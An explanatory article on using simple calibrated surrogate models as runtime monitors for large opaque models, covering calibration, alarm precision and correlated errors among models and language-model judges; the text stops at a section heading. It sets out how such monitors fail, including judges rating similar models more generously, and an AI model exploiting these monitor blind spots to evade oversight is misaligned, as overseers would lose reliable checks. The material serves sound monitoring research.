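# Simple calibrated surrogate models as runtime checks on large opaque models

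## What is a surrogate check, and what is calibration?

A surrogate check is a safeguard for a machine-learning model whose inner workings are too complicated for anyone to inspect directly. Engineers run a second, simpler model (the surrogate) beside the large model and choose a threshold for raising an alarm. The surrogate may be a list of hand-written rules, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known examples and whose uncertainty grows with distance from them) or a probe (a small classifier that reads the large model's internal activations). The check consists of the surrogate, its threshold and the action that an alarm triggers. The idea predates modern neural networks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists older names for it from robotics and railway signalling, including "safety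 kernel", "safety bag" and "guardian agent".

For example, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for a commercial program that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the program, but the vendor does not disclose its architecture or training data. The researchers therefore trained five networks on 18,370 public scans to answer the same yes/no question. The program and all five networks process each scan, and the check counts how many of the networks agree with the program. The radiologist can rely on the program's answer if all five agree, but disregards it and reads the scan in the usual way if few or none do.

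Hospitals have a practical need for this kind of check. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounted for about 76% of all AI-enabled medical devices with FDA authorisation as of December 2025. Many of those radiology tools run with little monitoring once a hospital has installed them.

### Four things a surrogate can predict

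The five networks in the hospital example predict the correct answer, which is whether there is a bleed. Engineers can also build a surrogate to predict the large model's output, the probability that the large model is wrong, or whether an output breaks a rule. The meaning of a disagreement depends on what the surrogate predicts.

When the surrogate predicts the correct answer to a yes/no question, a disagreement proves that one of the two models is wrong but doesn't show which. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may have made the same mistake. In Fang and colleagues' test, all five networks agreed with the detector's wrong answer on 138 of the 2,919 scans. Most of these scans showed either extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. Two models have shared errors when they make mistakes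 on the same inputs more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Shared errors limit every check of this type.

A surrogate that predicts the large model's output is an imitation. In *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics*, Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2020) give the standard method: collect the large model's predictions on a dataset, fit a linear model or a decision tree to those predictions, then measure the copy's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces them. People mostly build such copies to explain a large model, and as Moreira and colleagues point out, the copy learns the misclassified examples along with the rest. A perfect copy would therefore never raise an alarm, however wrong the large model was. When an imperfect copy disagrees with the large model, the disagreement doesn't directly show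 whether the large model is wrong. Either the copy is too crude to follow the large model on that input, or the large model has departed from its usual pattern.

The third option is to train the surrogate on a record of the large model's past successes and failures. The surrogate then estimates the probability that the large model is wrong, and this score takes the place of a disagreement between two answers. A high score means that the large model has failed on similar inputs before. One system that Ferreira and colleagues describe learned from a self-driving car's earlier disengagements, the moments when automated driving stopped, and used camera images and other data about the car's state to predict the next one. This kind of surrogate is hard to train when the large model is good, because there are few failures to learn from.

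A rule needs no training. For example, an object in a video should not keep appearing and disappearing from one frame to the next, so a monitor can flag an object detector whose output flickers. Researchers have also translated clauses of the highway code into logical assertions. If the rule's inputs are accurate, a flagged output has definitely broken the rule. The violation may still be harmless, and an output that breaks no rule may still be wrong. A detector that labels a cyclist as a signpost in every frame passes the flicker test.

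### Counting alarms

The bleed detector provides convenient counts for an example in which an alarm is raised if at least one of the five networks disagrees. This setting is stricter than the researchers recommend.

| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 454 | 848 | 1,302 |
| No alarm | 138 | 1,479 | 1,617 |
| Total | 592 | 2,327 | 2,919 |

The catch rate is the share of the large model's errors that set off an alarm, here 454 of 592, or 77%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that set off an alarm, here 848 of 2,327, or 36%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error, here 454 of 1,302, or 35%. Fang and colleagues use a narrower alarm and define the false-alarm rate differently, so their published figures, all below 2%, are not comparable with the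 36% here.

The totals don't show how many errors were missed bleeds, which a hospital would want to know. According to the paper's breakdown, missed bleeds made up 532 of the detector's 592 errors and 117 of the 138 errors that occurred without an alarm.

Unlike the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, alarm precision also depends by definition on how often the large model errs. In this test the detector was wrong on 20% of scans, partly because the researchers used a collection in which 45% of patients had a bleed. If it were wrong on only 2% of scans, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, 10,000 scans would produce about 153 genuine alarms and about 3,570 false ones, a precision of 4%. Fang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with their own thresholds. Among scans that the detector had read as clear, the gain in accuracy from alarms exceeded the false-alarm rate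 when 30% of patients had a bleed (3.4% against 1.1%), but not when 5% did (0.41% against 1.4%). Both gains assume that the radiologist always gets the second reading right.

### Calibration

Many surrogates output a probability, and users have to decide how much to trust it. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The table below shows ten outputs of an invented large model, five of them wrong, with the probability of error that each of three surrogates assigned in advance.

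| Output | Large model wrong? | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |

Surrogate B is calibrated because four of the five outputs it rated 80% likely to be wrong were wrong, as was one of the five it rated at 20%. Surrogate C sorts the outputs into the same two groups but is overconfident, giving 95% where it should have given 80% and 5% where it should have given 20%. Surrogate A is also calibrated, because it rated every output at 50% and half of them were wrong. However, it is useless as a check because it gives every output the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

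A lacks sharpness, the degree to which predictions separate cases that turn out differently. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) makes this point with a constant predictor like A. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025), a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence gets a perfect calibration score on seven cats, two dogs and a toad.

That score is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the most common measure. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. A and B score 0 and C scores 0.15. The result depends on the bins. Pavlovic explains that using few bins biases the estimate, while using many leaves too few cases in each and makes it noisy. *V-ECE* (2026)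 adds that the usual estimator tends to overstate the error.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* splits this squared error into three parts:

squared error = variance of the outcome − sharpness + miscalibration

In the example, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 for every surrogate. A has no sharpness and no miscalibration, so it scores 0.25. B's sharpness lowers its score by 0.09, to 0.16. C is equally sharp, but its miscalibration adds 0.0225, so it scores 0.1825. The miscalibrated C therefore scores better than the calibrated A, as it should if the purpose is to find errors. Being both sharp and calibrated is harder than being either alone, because, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*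 (2026) notes, calibration is more difficult on more informative predictions.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen acceptable output, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B and C both score 0.8, because AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities.

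Ten rows are enough to illustrate calibration but too few to establish it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb from medical statistics that at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome are needed. For a surrogate that predicts errors, the rarer outcome is normally the error. If the large model errs once in a hundred outputs, someone has to label about 10,000 to 20,000 outputs to find that many errors.

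A model that checks another model is not necessarily calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined guard models, which are language models that flag harmful text, and found that they tended to be overconfident, like surrogate C.

### Why past calibration can fail

A model is calibrated with respect to a particular population of cases. If the population changes, a model that was calibrated last year may not be calibrated now, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, list ordinary causes: changes in the proportions of image classes, the weather, a car's camera setup, or a hospital's imaging protocol.

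Suppose a surrogate puts the probability of error at 20% for a certain group of scans. Half of the scans are clear and half are blurred, and the large model errs on 5% of the clear ones and 35% of the blurred ones. The average error rate is 20%, so the surrogate is calibrated. Then the hospital buys a scanner that blurs nine images in ten. The large model now errs on 32% of the group, but the surrogate's output is still 20%. The large model's error rates on clear and blurred scans are the same as before, but more of the scans are blurred. This is covariate shift, which *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. The paper also cites earlier findings that the probabilities deep networks assign are overconfident to begin with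 and become more so under a shift.

Simple models can also lose calibration over time. EuroSCORE is a risk score that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and observed mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times the observed mortality, which had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. An alarm set at a predicted risk of 7% would not have flagged the average patient at the start but would have by the end, even though surgery had become safer. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracks calibration separately from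 AUROC because changes in the incidence of the outcome don't affect AUROC.

Recalibrating a model for a new setting is often easy with labeled data from that setting. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another, which made the predicted probabilities inaccurate, and the researchers corrected them by adjusting a single constant, the model's intercept. Without labels from the new setting, the options are worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. For single models, the best remedy was to mix a small number of unrelated images (photographs of textures) into the calibration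 data. However, improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original kind of data, so an engineer who expects a shift has to decide how much worse calibration on current data to accept.

### What "simple" may mean

Ferreira and colleagues say simplicity is a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them reliable. A simple model may have few parameters, or it may need little compute to run. It may also be readable, so that a person can follow how it arrives at an output, or verifiable, so that an engineer can prove something about its behaviour on every input. A rule that compares a robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle has all four properties, which is perhaps why people tend to treat them as one.

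A model can be small or quick to run without being readable. A probe with a few thousand weights takes very little compute, but being small doesn't make it readable, because its inputs are activations that have no human names. A decision tree with ten thousand branches also runs quickly, and anyone can trace a single path through it, but nobody can understand the whole tree. The five networks that check the bleed detector are deep convolutional networks that are neither small nor readable, and they add five computations to every scan. Their advantage is that the researchers trained them separately and know how they are built. Fang and colleagues usually got the best error detection from large networks trained on the full training set, but when only 5% of patients had a bleed, small networks trained on a twentieth of the data did best.

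A check can also be too simple for its task. A laser rangefinder is easy to reason about, but it cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, and a car that stops for every object it senses is hardly usable. A better rule requires a neural network to identify the pedestrians, so the rule is still readable but depends on an opaque input.

### What an alarm sets off

The simplest response is to block the output, so that the system gives no answer. A system that has to keep running needs a fallback, such as the simpler controller that takes over in the Simplex design from control engineering. The system can also escalate the flagged case to a check that uses more resources or to a person, as with the CT scans. Or it can just log the case for later labelling and retraining, which doesn't help the current patient or passenger but may improve the next version of the model.

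The tolerable number of false alarms depends on this choice. At the strict setting in the table of counts, logging would use some storage, while escalation would send 45% of all scans back for a full reading. Fallbacks can also be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a simple controller is hard to design for a vehicle that depends on machine vision, so the usual default is to hand control to a human driver or to brake. A sudden handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway. Most of the studies they survey cover only how the monitor raises a flag, not what the system does next.

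## How much does a disagreement reveal?

When the two models disagree on a yes/no question, the surrogate is usually wrong, because it is the weaker model. Alarm precision depends on how accurate each model is and on whether they fail on the same inputs.

Suppose the large model is right on 95% of inputs and the surrogate on 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the surrogate is no more likely to fail on an input that the large model gets wrong than on any other. Over 10,000 inputs the counts are:

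| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Large model wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The models disagree on 2,300 inputs, or 23%. If every disagreement raises an alarm, the catch rate is 80% (400 of 500 errors), but the alarm precision is only 17% (400 of 2,300 alarms). A reviewer has to look at about six flagged outputs to find one error.

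Reading the outputs on which the two models disagree is still better than reading outputs at random. The large model is wrong on 5% of all inputs, 17% of the disputed ones and 1.3% of those on which the models agree. A reviewer who reads the disputed 23% finds 80% of the errors.

As with the bleed detector, precision drops when the large model errs less often. If the large model is 99.5% accurate, it makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, and the surrogate catches 40 of them. The surrogate is as accurate as before, so it still makes 2,000 mistakes, and 1,990 of these are now false alarms. Precision falls to 2%.

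### Alarms from confident answers only

A calibrated surrogate can do better if its confidence varies. Suppose its confidence is 98% on 40% of inputs and 68% on the rest, which still averages 80%. Engineers could raise an alarm only when the surrogate disagrees with the large model and its confidence is 98%.

With its accuracy back at 95%, the large model makes 200 errors on the 4,000 inputs where the surrogate is confident. The surrogate is right on 196 of those 200, and wrong on 76 of the 3,800 inputs that the large model gets right. The check therefore raises 272 alarms, of which 196 flag real errors, a precision of 72%. It catches only 39% of all the large model's errors, mainly because another 300 fall on inputs where the surrogate is unsure and the check raises no alarm.

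The 72% precision assumes that the surrogate is calibrated. If it stated 98% confidence but was right only 90% of the time, precision would be 32%, and nobody could tell from the alarms alone. Even a calibrated surrogate is less reliable when the large model contradicts it, because contradiction by a good model is evidence that the surrogate is wrong. The surrogate is right on 98% of its confident answers overall, but on only 72% of those that the large model contradicts.

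The calculation also assumes that the large model is equally likely to err on every input. That is unlikely, because the inputs on which a simple model is 98% confident are probably easy, and a large model should do well on them too. If the large model errs on 1% of those inputs, it makes 40 errors there. The check catches 39 of them and raises 79 false alarms, for a precision of 33%. If the large model's overall error rate is still 5%, the remaining 460 errors are all among the harder inputs, and the catch rate drops to 8%.

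### The q > p rule

All these precisions follow from one formula. Let p be the probability that the large model is right on a particular input, and q the surrogate's calibrated confidence in its own answer. A disagreement on a yes/no question can arise in two ways. Either the large model is wrong and the surrogate right, which has probability (1 − p)q if errors are independent, or the large model is right and the surrogate wrong, which has probability p(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the large model is wrong:

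odds = ((1 − p)/p) × (q/(1 − q))

In the opening example, p is 95% and q is 80%, so the odds are 1/19 × 4, or 4 to 19, which is the 17% probability found above. The odds exceed 1 when (1 − p)q > p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p. An alarm is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if the surrogate's confidence exceeds the large model's reliability on that input.

The table gives the resulting precision for several combinations.

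| Surrogate's confidence (q) | p = 80% | p = 95% | p = 99% | p = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 35% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% | 33% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 91% | 83% |

The rule compares the models input by input, so a surrogate that is worse on average can still be the better guide in places. What it needs is a region where the large model is unreliable and the surrogate is not. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested something close to this with a panel of seven language models that judged whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. A separate signal came from running a fifth of each program's tests. When the judges split 4–3, the panel's majority was right only 62% of the time and the test signal 82%. Letting the signal decide those cases, 16% of the total, raised the panel's overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. (Using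 the signal alone for every program would have given 87.6%, so this panel was not worth keeping for its accuracy.)

The condition q > p matters most when an alarm replaces the large model's answer with the surrogate's. The requirement is weaker when an alarm sends the case to a human reviewer instead. If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a review, and reviewers always spot the error, review is worthwhile whenever precision is above 5%.

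The formula also assumes that the two answers were equally likely before either model processed the input. Suppose instead that 5% of scans show a bleed. The large model gives a 99% probability of no bleed, and the surrogate gives an 80% probability of a bleed. The formula puts the chance that the large model is wrong at 4%. But both probabilities already account for the rarity of bleeds, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing the resulting odds by the prior odds of a bleed, 1 to 19, corrects this and gives 43%. A calibrated surrogate assigns 80% to a rare condition only when the input contains strong evidence for it. When the surrogate favors the common answer instead, the formula overstates the chance that the large model is wrong.

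### What shared errors do to the example

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the two models' errors are independent. Models can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. In the version with easy and hard inputs, the errors are independent within each group, but both models make most of their errors on the hard inputs. As a result, the surrogate is wrong on 30% of the inputs the large model gets wrong, compared with 20% of all inputs.

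The two models can share more errors than difficulty alone would produce. Suppose the surrogate is still 80% accurate but fails on half of the large model's 500 errors. If every disagreement raises an alarm, the check catches the other 250 errors, and the surrogate's remaining 1,750 mistakes cause false alarms. The catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, and precision falls from 17% to 12.5%.

If the surrogate also failed on five of every six of the large model's errors, the precision of its alarms would be 5%, the same as the large model's overall error rate, so reviewing alarms would find errors no faster than reviewing outputs at random. If the two models' errors overlapped even more, a disagreement would be mild evidence that the large model was right.

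Engineers can't see any of this in the surrogate's accuracy, which is 80% throughout, and the number of alarms only falls from 2,300 to 2,000. To find the overlap, they have to collect known errors of the large model and count how many the surrogate also makes.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Engineers calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that independently written programs fail independently.

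Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

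Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine did so 325 times, although their individual failure rates predict about two joint failures.

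Some of the faults show how this happens without copying. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but false at the limited precision the task required. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the possible orders of the points. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

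The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to others. Some advocates of multi-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, against 115 expected. Using different programming languages often did not make the failures differ. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once,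 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Having three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one poor program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting works fairly well against a single bad model, but does little about a mistake that most of the voters make.

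### Language models that fail together

Language models have more in common than students at two universities, since their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Measuring the overlap takes some care, because two accurate models agree on most inputs just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

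CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own stated probabilities. Expected agreement is the probability that two models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means observed agreement equals expected agreement, and 1 is the maximum.

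In the worked example, the independent models agree on 77% of inputs, which is the expected rate, so CAPA is 0. When the surrogate fails on half of the large model's errors, agreement rises to 80% and CAPA to 0.13. CAPA is still only 0.28 when alarms become no better than random picks. A seemingly low score can therefore mean that the check is nearly useless, at least for models with these accuracies.

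Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Using a different architecture, such as Mamba instead of the usual transformer, did not seem to be enough to make models less similar.

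In the same paper, nine language models graded other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The link between similarity and higher scores is a correlation across existing models, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

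In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another public leaderboard. On Helm, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

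Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement when both were wrong was about 13 percentage points higher. Some pairs gave nearly identical wrong answers for no known reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

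This measure matters for checks on questions with more than two options, where a surrogate that gives a different wrong answer still raises an alarm. In the opening example with four options and independent failures, the catch rate would be 93% if wrong answers were random, because the surrogate would contradict the large model on most of the questions both get wrong. With 60% agreement on wrong answers, the catch rate is 88%, and with complete agreement it falls back to 80%. Kim and colleagues' figures don't measure how often both models are wrong, which has a larger effect on the catch rate.

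An October 2026 benchmark of Colombian law found a still higher rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated that average, so it may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm. If the figure is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

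The benchmark's models averaged 75% accuracy. A majority vote of 15 models at that level would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone couldn't show which one.

Agreement among several language models is therefore weak reassurance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k voters with average error correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters, which here comes to 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their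 errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, accounted for only 7% of the shortfall from independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer grading of difficulty.

Choosing a model from another family reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to validate product labels and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. In the worked example, the surrogate that fails on half of the large model's errors has an error correlation of only 0.17.

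### Does a different kind of surrogate help?

These results are about language models checking language models, whereas a surrogate check uses a simpler model that might fail in different places. Being smaller is not enough to ensure that it does. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned language models with one to three billion parameters and others with seven to nine billion on the same kinds of yes/no task. The larger models reached 86.3% accuracy, and the estimated ceiling rose to 89.2% when it included what only the small models had learned. That suggests that the small models, at 79% accuracy, were right on only about a fifth of the larger models' errors. If the two groups' errors had been independent, the small models would have been right on almost four fifths of them.

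Some of those apparent catches may also come from bad labels. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) examined items that a small model almost always got right and a large one almost always got wrong, and found that a disproportionate number had wrong or debatable labels. Some were correctly labelled, so small models do get some items right that larger ones miss, but a test that treats every label as correct will overstate how many.

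The best evidence for a different kind of surrogate comes from political science. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared large language models with RoBERTa, a much smaller network they trained on human-labelled examples of each task. They measured overlap as the number of texts that two models both misclassified, divided by the number that at least one misclassified. In two datasets, the large language models' overlap with one another was 0.52 and 0.63, but their overlap with RoBERTa was only 0.24 and 0.27. Independent errors would have given about 0.13 and 0.12.

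In the first dataset, which sorted tweets into civil and uncivil, all five language-model configurations misclassified the same 298 tweets. RoBERTa got 182 of them right, or 61%. In the second dataset, which concerned threats, the language models all misclassified 44 texts in the "unclear" category, and RoBERTa got only one of them right. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suspect that the category has blurry boundaries, in which case no surrogate trained on those labels would help much.

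RoBERTa differs from the large models in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A smaller study suggests that architecture is not the main cause. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) compared three large language models with mDeBERTa, a network of the same general type as RoBERTa that had not been trained on examples of the task. Each model sorted 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews into positive and negative. The large models' accuracies were 95% to 97%, and mDeBERTa's were 92% and 88%, similar to those in the worked example.

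The researchers report an error overlap of about 24% and conclude that the two kinds of model complement each other. Their other figures are less encouraging for a surrogate check. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on French, made 16 errors, and all four models were wrong on about 10 reviews, so mDeBERTa can have caught at most 6 of the 16. At best, 6 of its 35 disagreements with Gemini pointed to a Gemini error, a precision of 17%. On negative Japanese reviews, each large model made 6 to 8 errors, and mDeBERTa, which made 39, shared 6 or 7 of them. The overlap figure is low because most of mDeBERTa's errors were its own. But a check depends on how many of the large model's errors the surrogate avoids, and mDeBERTa shared most of them. The counts are small, but they show that an overlap score that treats both models alike can be low even when the surrogate catches few of the large model's errors.

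A check that gets its evidence in another way should have a better chance of making independent errors. Shu's program tests are an example, since running code has little in common with reading it. On one set of programming problems, the test signal's errors had a correlation of −0.04 with the judges' errors, against 0.26 between judges. But on the larger set the figures were 0.31 and 0.28, so the tests were no more independent than another judge. The favourable result also rests on only about three errors, since the test signal was 99.3% accurate on 420 programs. The tests were a subset of those that defined the correct answer, so they could never reject a correct program, an advantage few real checks have.

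Access to different information may matter more than a different design. Several of the Colombian questions that nearly every model missed referred to a government resolution that was not in the prompt, or to a court ruling more recent than the models' training data. Another model with the same gap would probably miss them too, while a simple lookup in the current legal texts might not. Likewise, RoBERTa's advantage may have come from the human labels, which reflected the researchers' own definitions of each category.

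Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a short list of possible answers. When outputs are free text, two good answers can differ in every word, so researchers use other signals, such as the probability one language model assigns to another's text. Probes differ again because they read the large model's own activations and could inherit its mistakes. Outside the test signal, none of these studies measured a surrogate built to check one particular large model, so engineers cannot use them to estimate what share of that model's errors a surrogate would catch. Running the surrogate on a few hundred inputs that the large model is known to get wrong would give a direct estimate.

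## How can a Gaussian process check a neural network?

A network's known errors can be used to train a surrogate as well as to test one. A Gaussian process fitted to those errors predicts how wrong the network will be on a new input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

### Gaussian process regression

Suppose an engineer knows a network's error on some inputs and wants to predict it on others. Gaussian process regression assumes that similar inputs have similar errors. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the errors at two inputs, x and x′. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the radial basis function kernel:

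k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of the error before anyone has seen any data, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. If both equal 1, the covariance is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3.

Without data, the process predicts an error of zero everywhere, with variance s². Once the engineer has observed errors r at n inputs, the prediction for a new input x* is a normal distribution with

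mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r

variance = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

K is the n × n table of covariances among the known inputs, k is the list of covariances between the new input and each known one, σ² is the variance of any observation noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the known errors, with the most weight on those from nearby inputs. The variance starts at s² and shrinks when known inputs are close to the new one.

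For example, suppose a network's output was 1.0 too low at x = 0 and 0.5 too low at x = 2, with no noise and with s² and ℓ both equal to 1. The mean then works out as 0.95 × k(x*, 0) + 0.37 × k(x*, 2), which gives the following predictions:

| New input x* | Predicted error | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
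| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inputs x = 1 and x = 3 are both one unit from the nearest observation, but x = 1 has an observation on each side, so the prediction there has lower variance. At x = 5, the two observations barely change the prediction from what it was before there were any data.

The errors r don't appear in the formula for the variance. If the two known errors had been 1.0 and −5.0, the variance column would be the same. A high variance therefore means that the input is unfamiliar, which isn't the same as the network being wrong. (In practice the errors have an indirect influence, because engineers choose s², ℓ and σ² to fit them.)

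The accuracy of the variance also depends on the kernel. With a length scale of 3 instead of 1, the variance at x = 5 would be 0.48. A Gaussian process always produces an uncertainty, but someone has to compare that uncertainty with real errors before calling the process calibrated.

The exact method takes a number of operations proportional to n³ to invert K, and memory proportional to n² to store it. With 50,000 examples, K has 2.5 billion entries. Sparse approximations summarise the data with m "inducing points", artificial inputs whose positions can be tuned during fitting. This reduces the operations to about nm² and the memory to about nm. With 50 inducing points and 50,000 examples, the computation shrinks by a factor of about a million and the memory by a factor of about a thousand. The approximation loses detail, because 50 points can't describe a network whose errors lie in hundreds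 of small, separate pockets.

### RIO: predicting the size of the error

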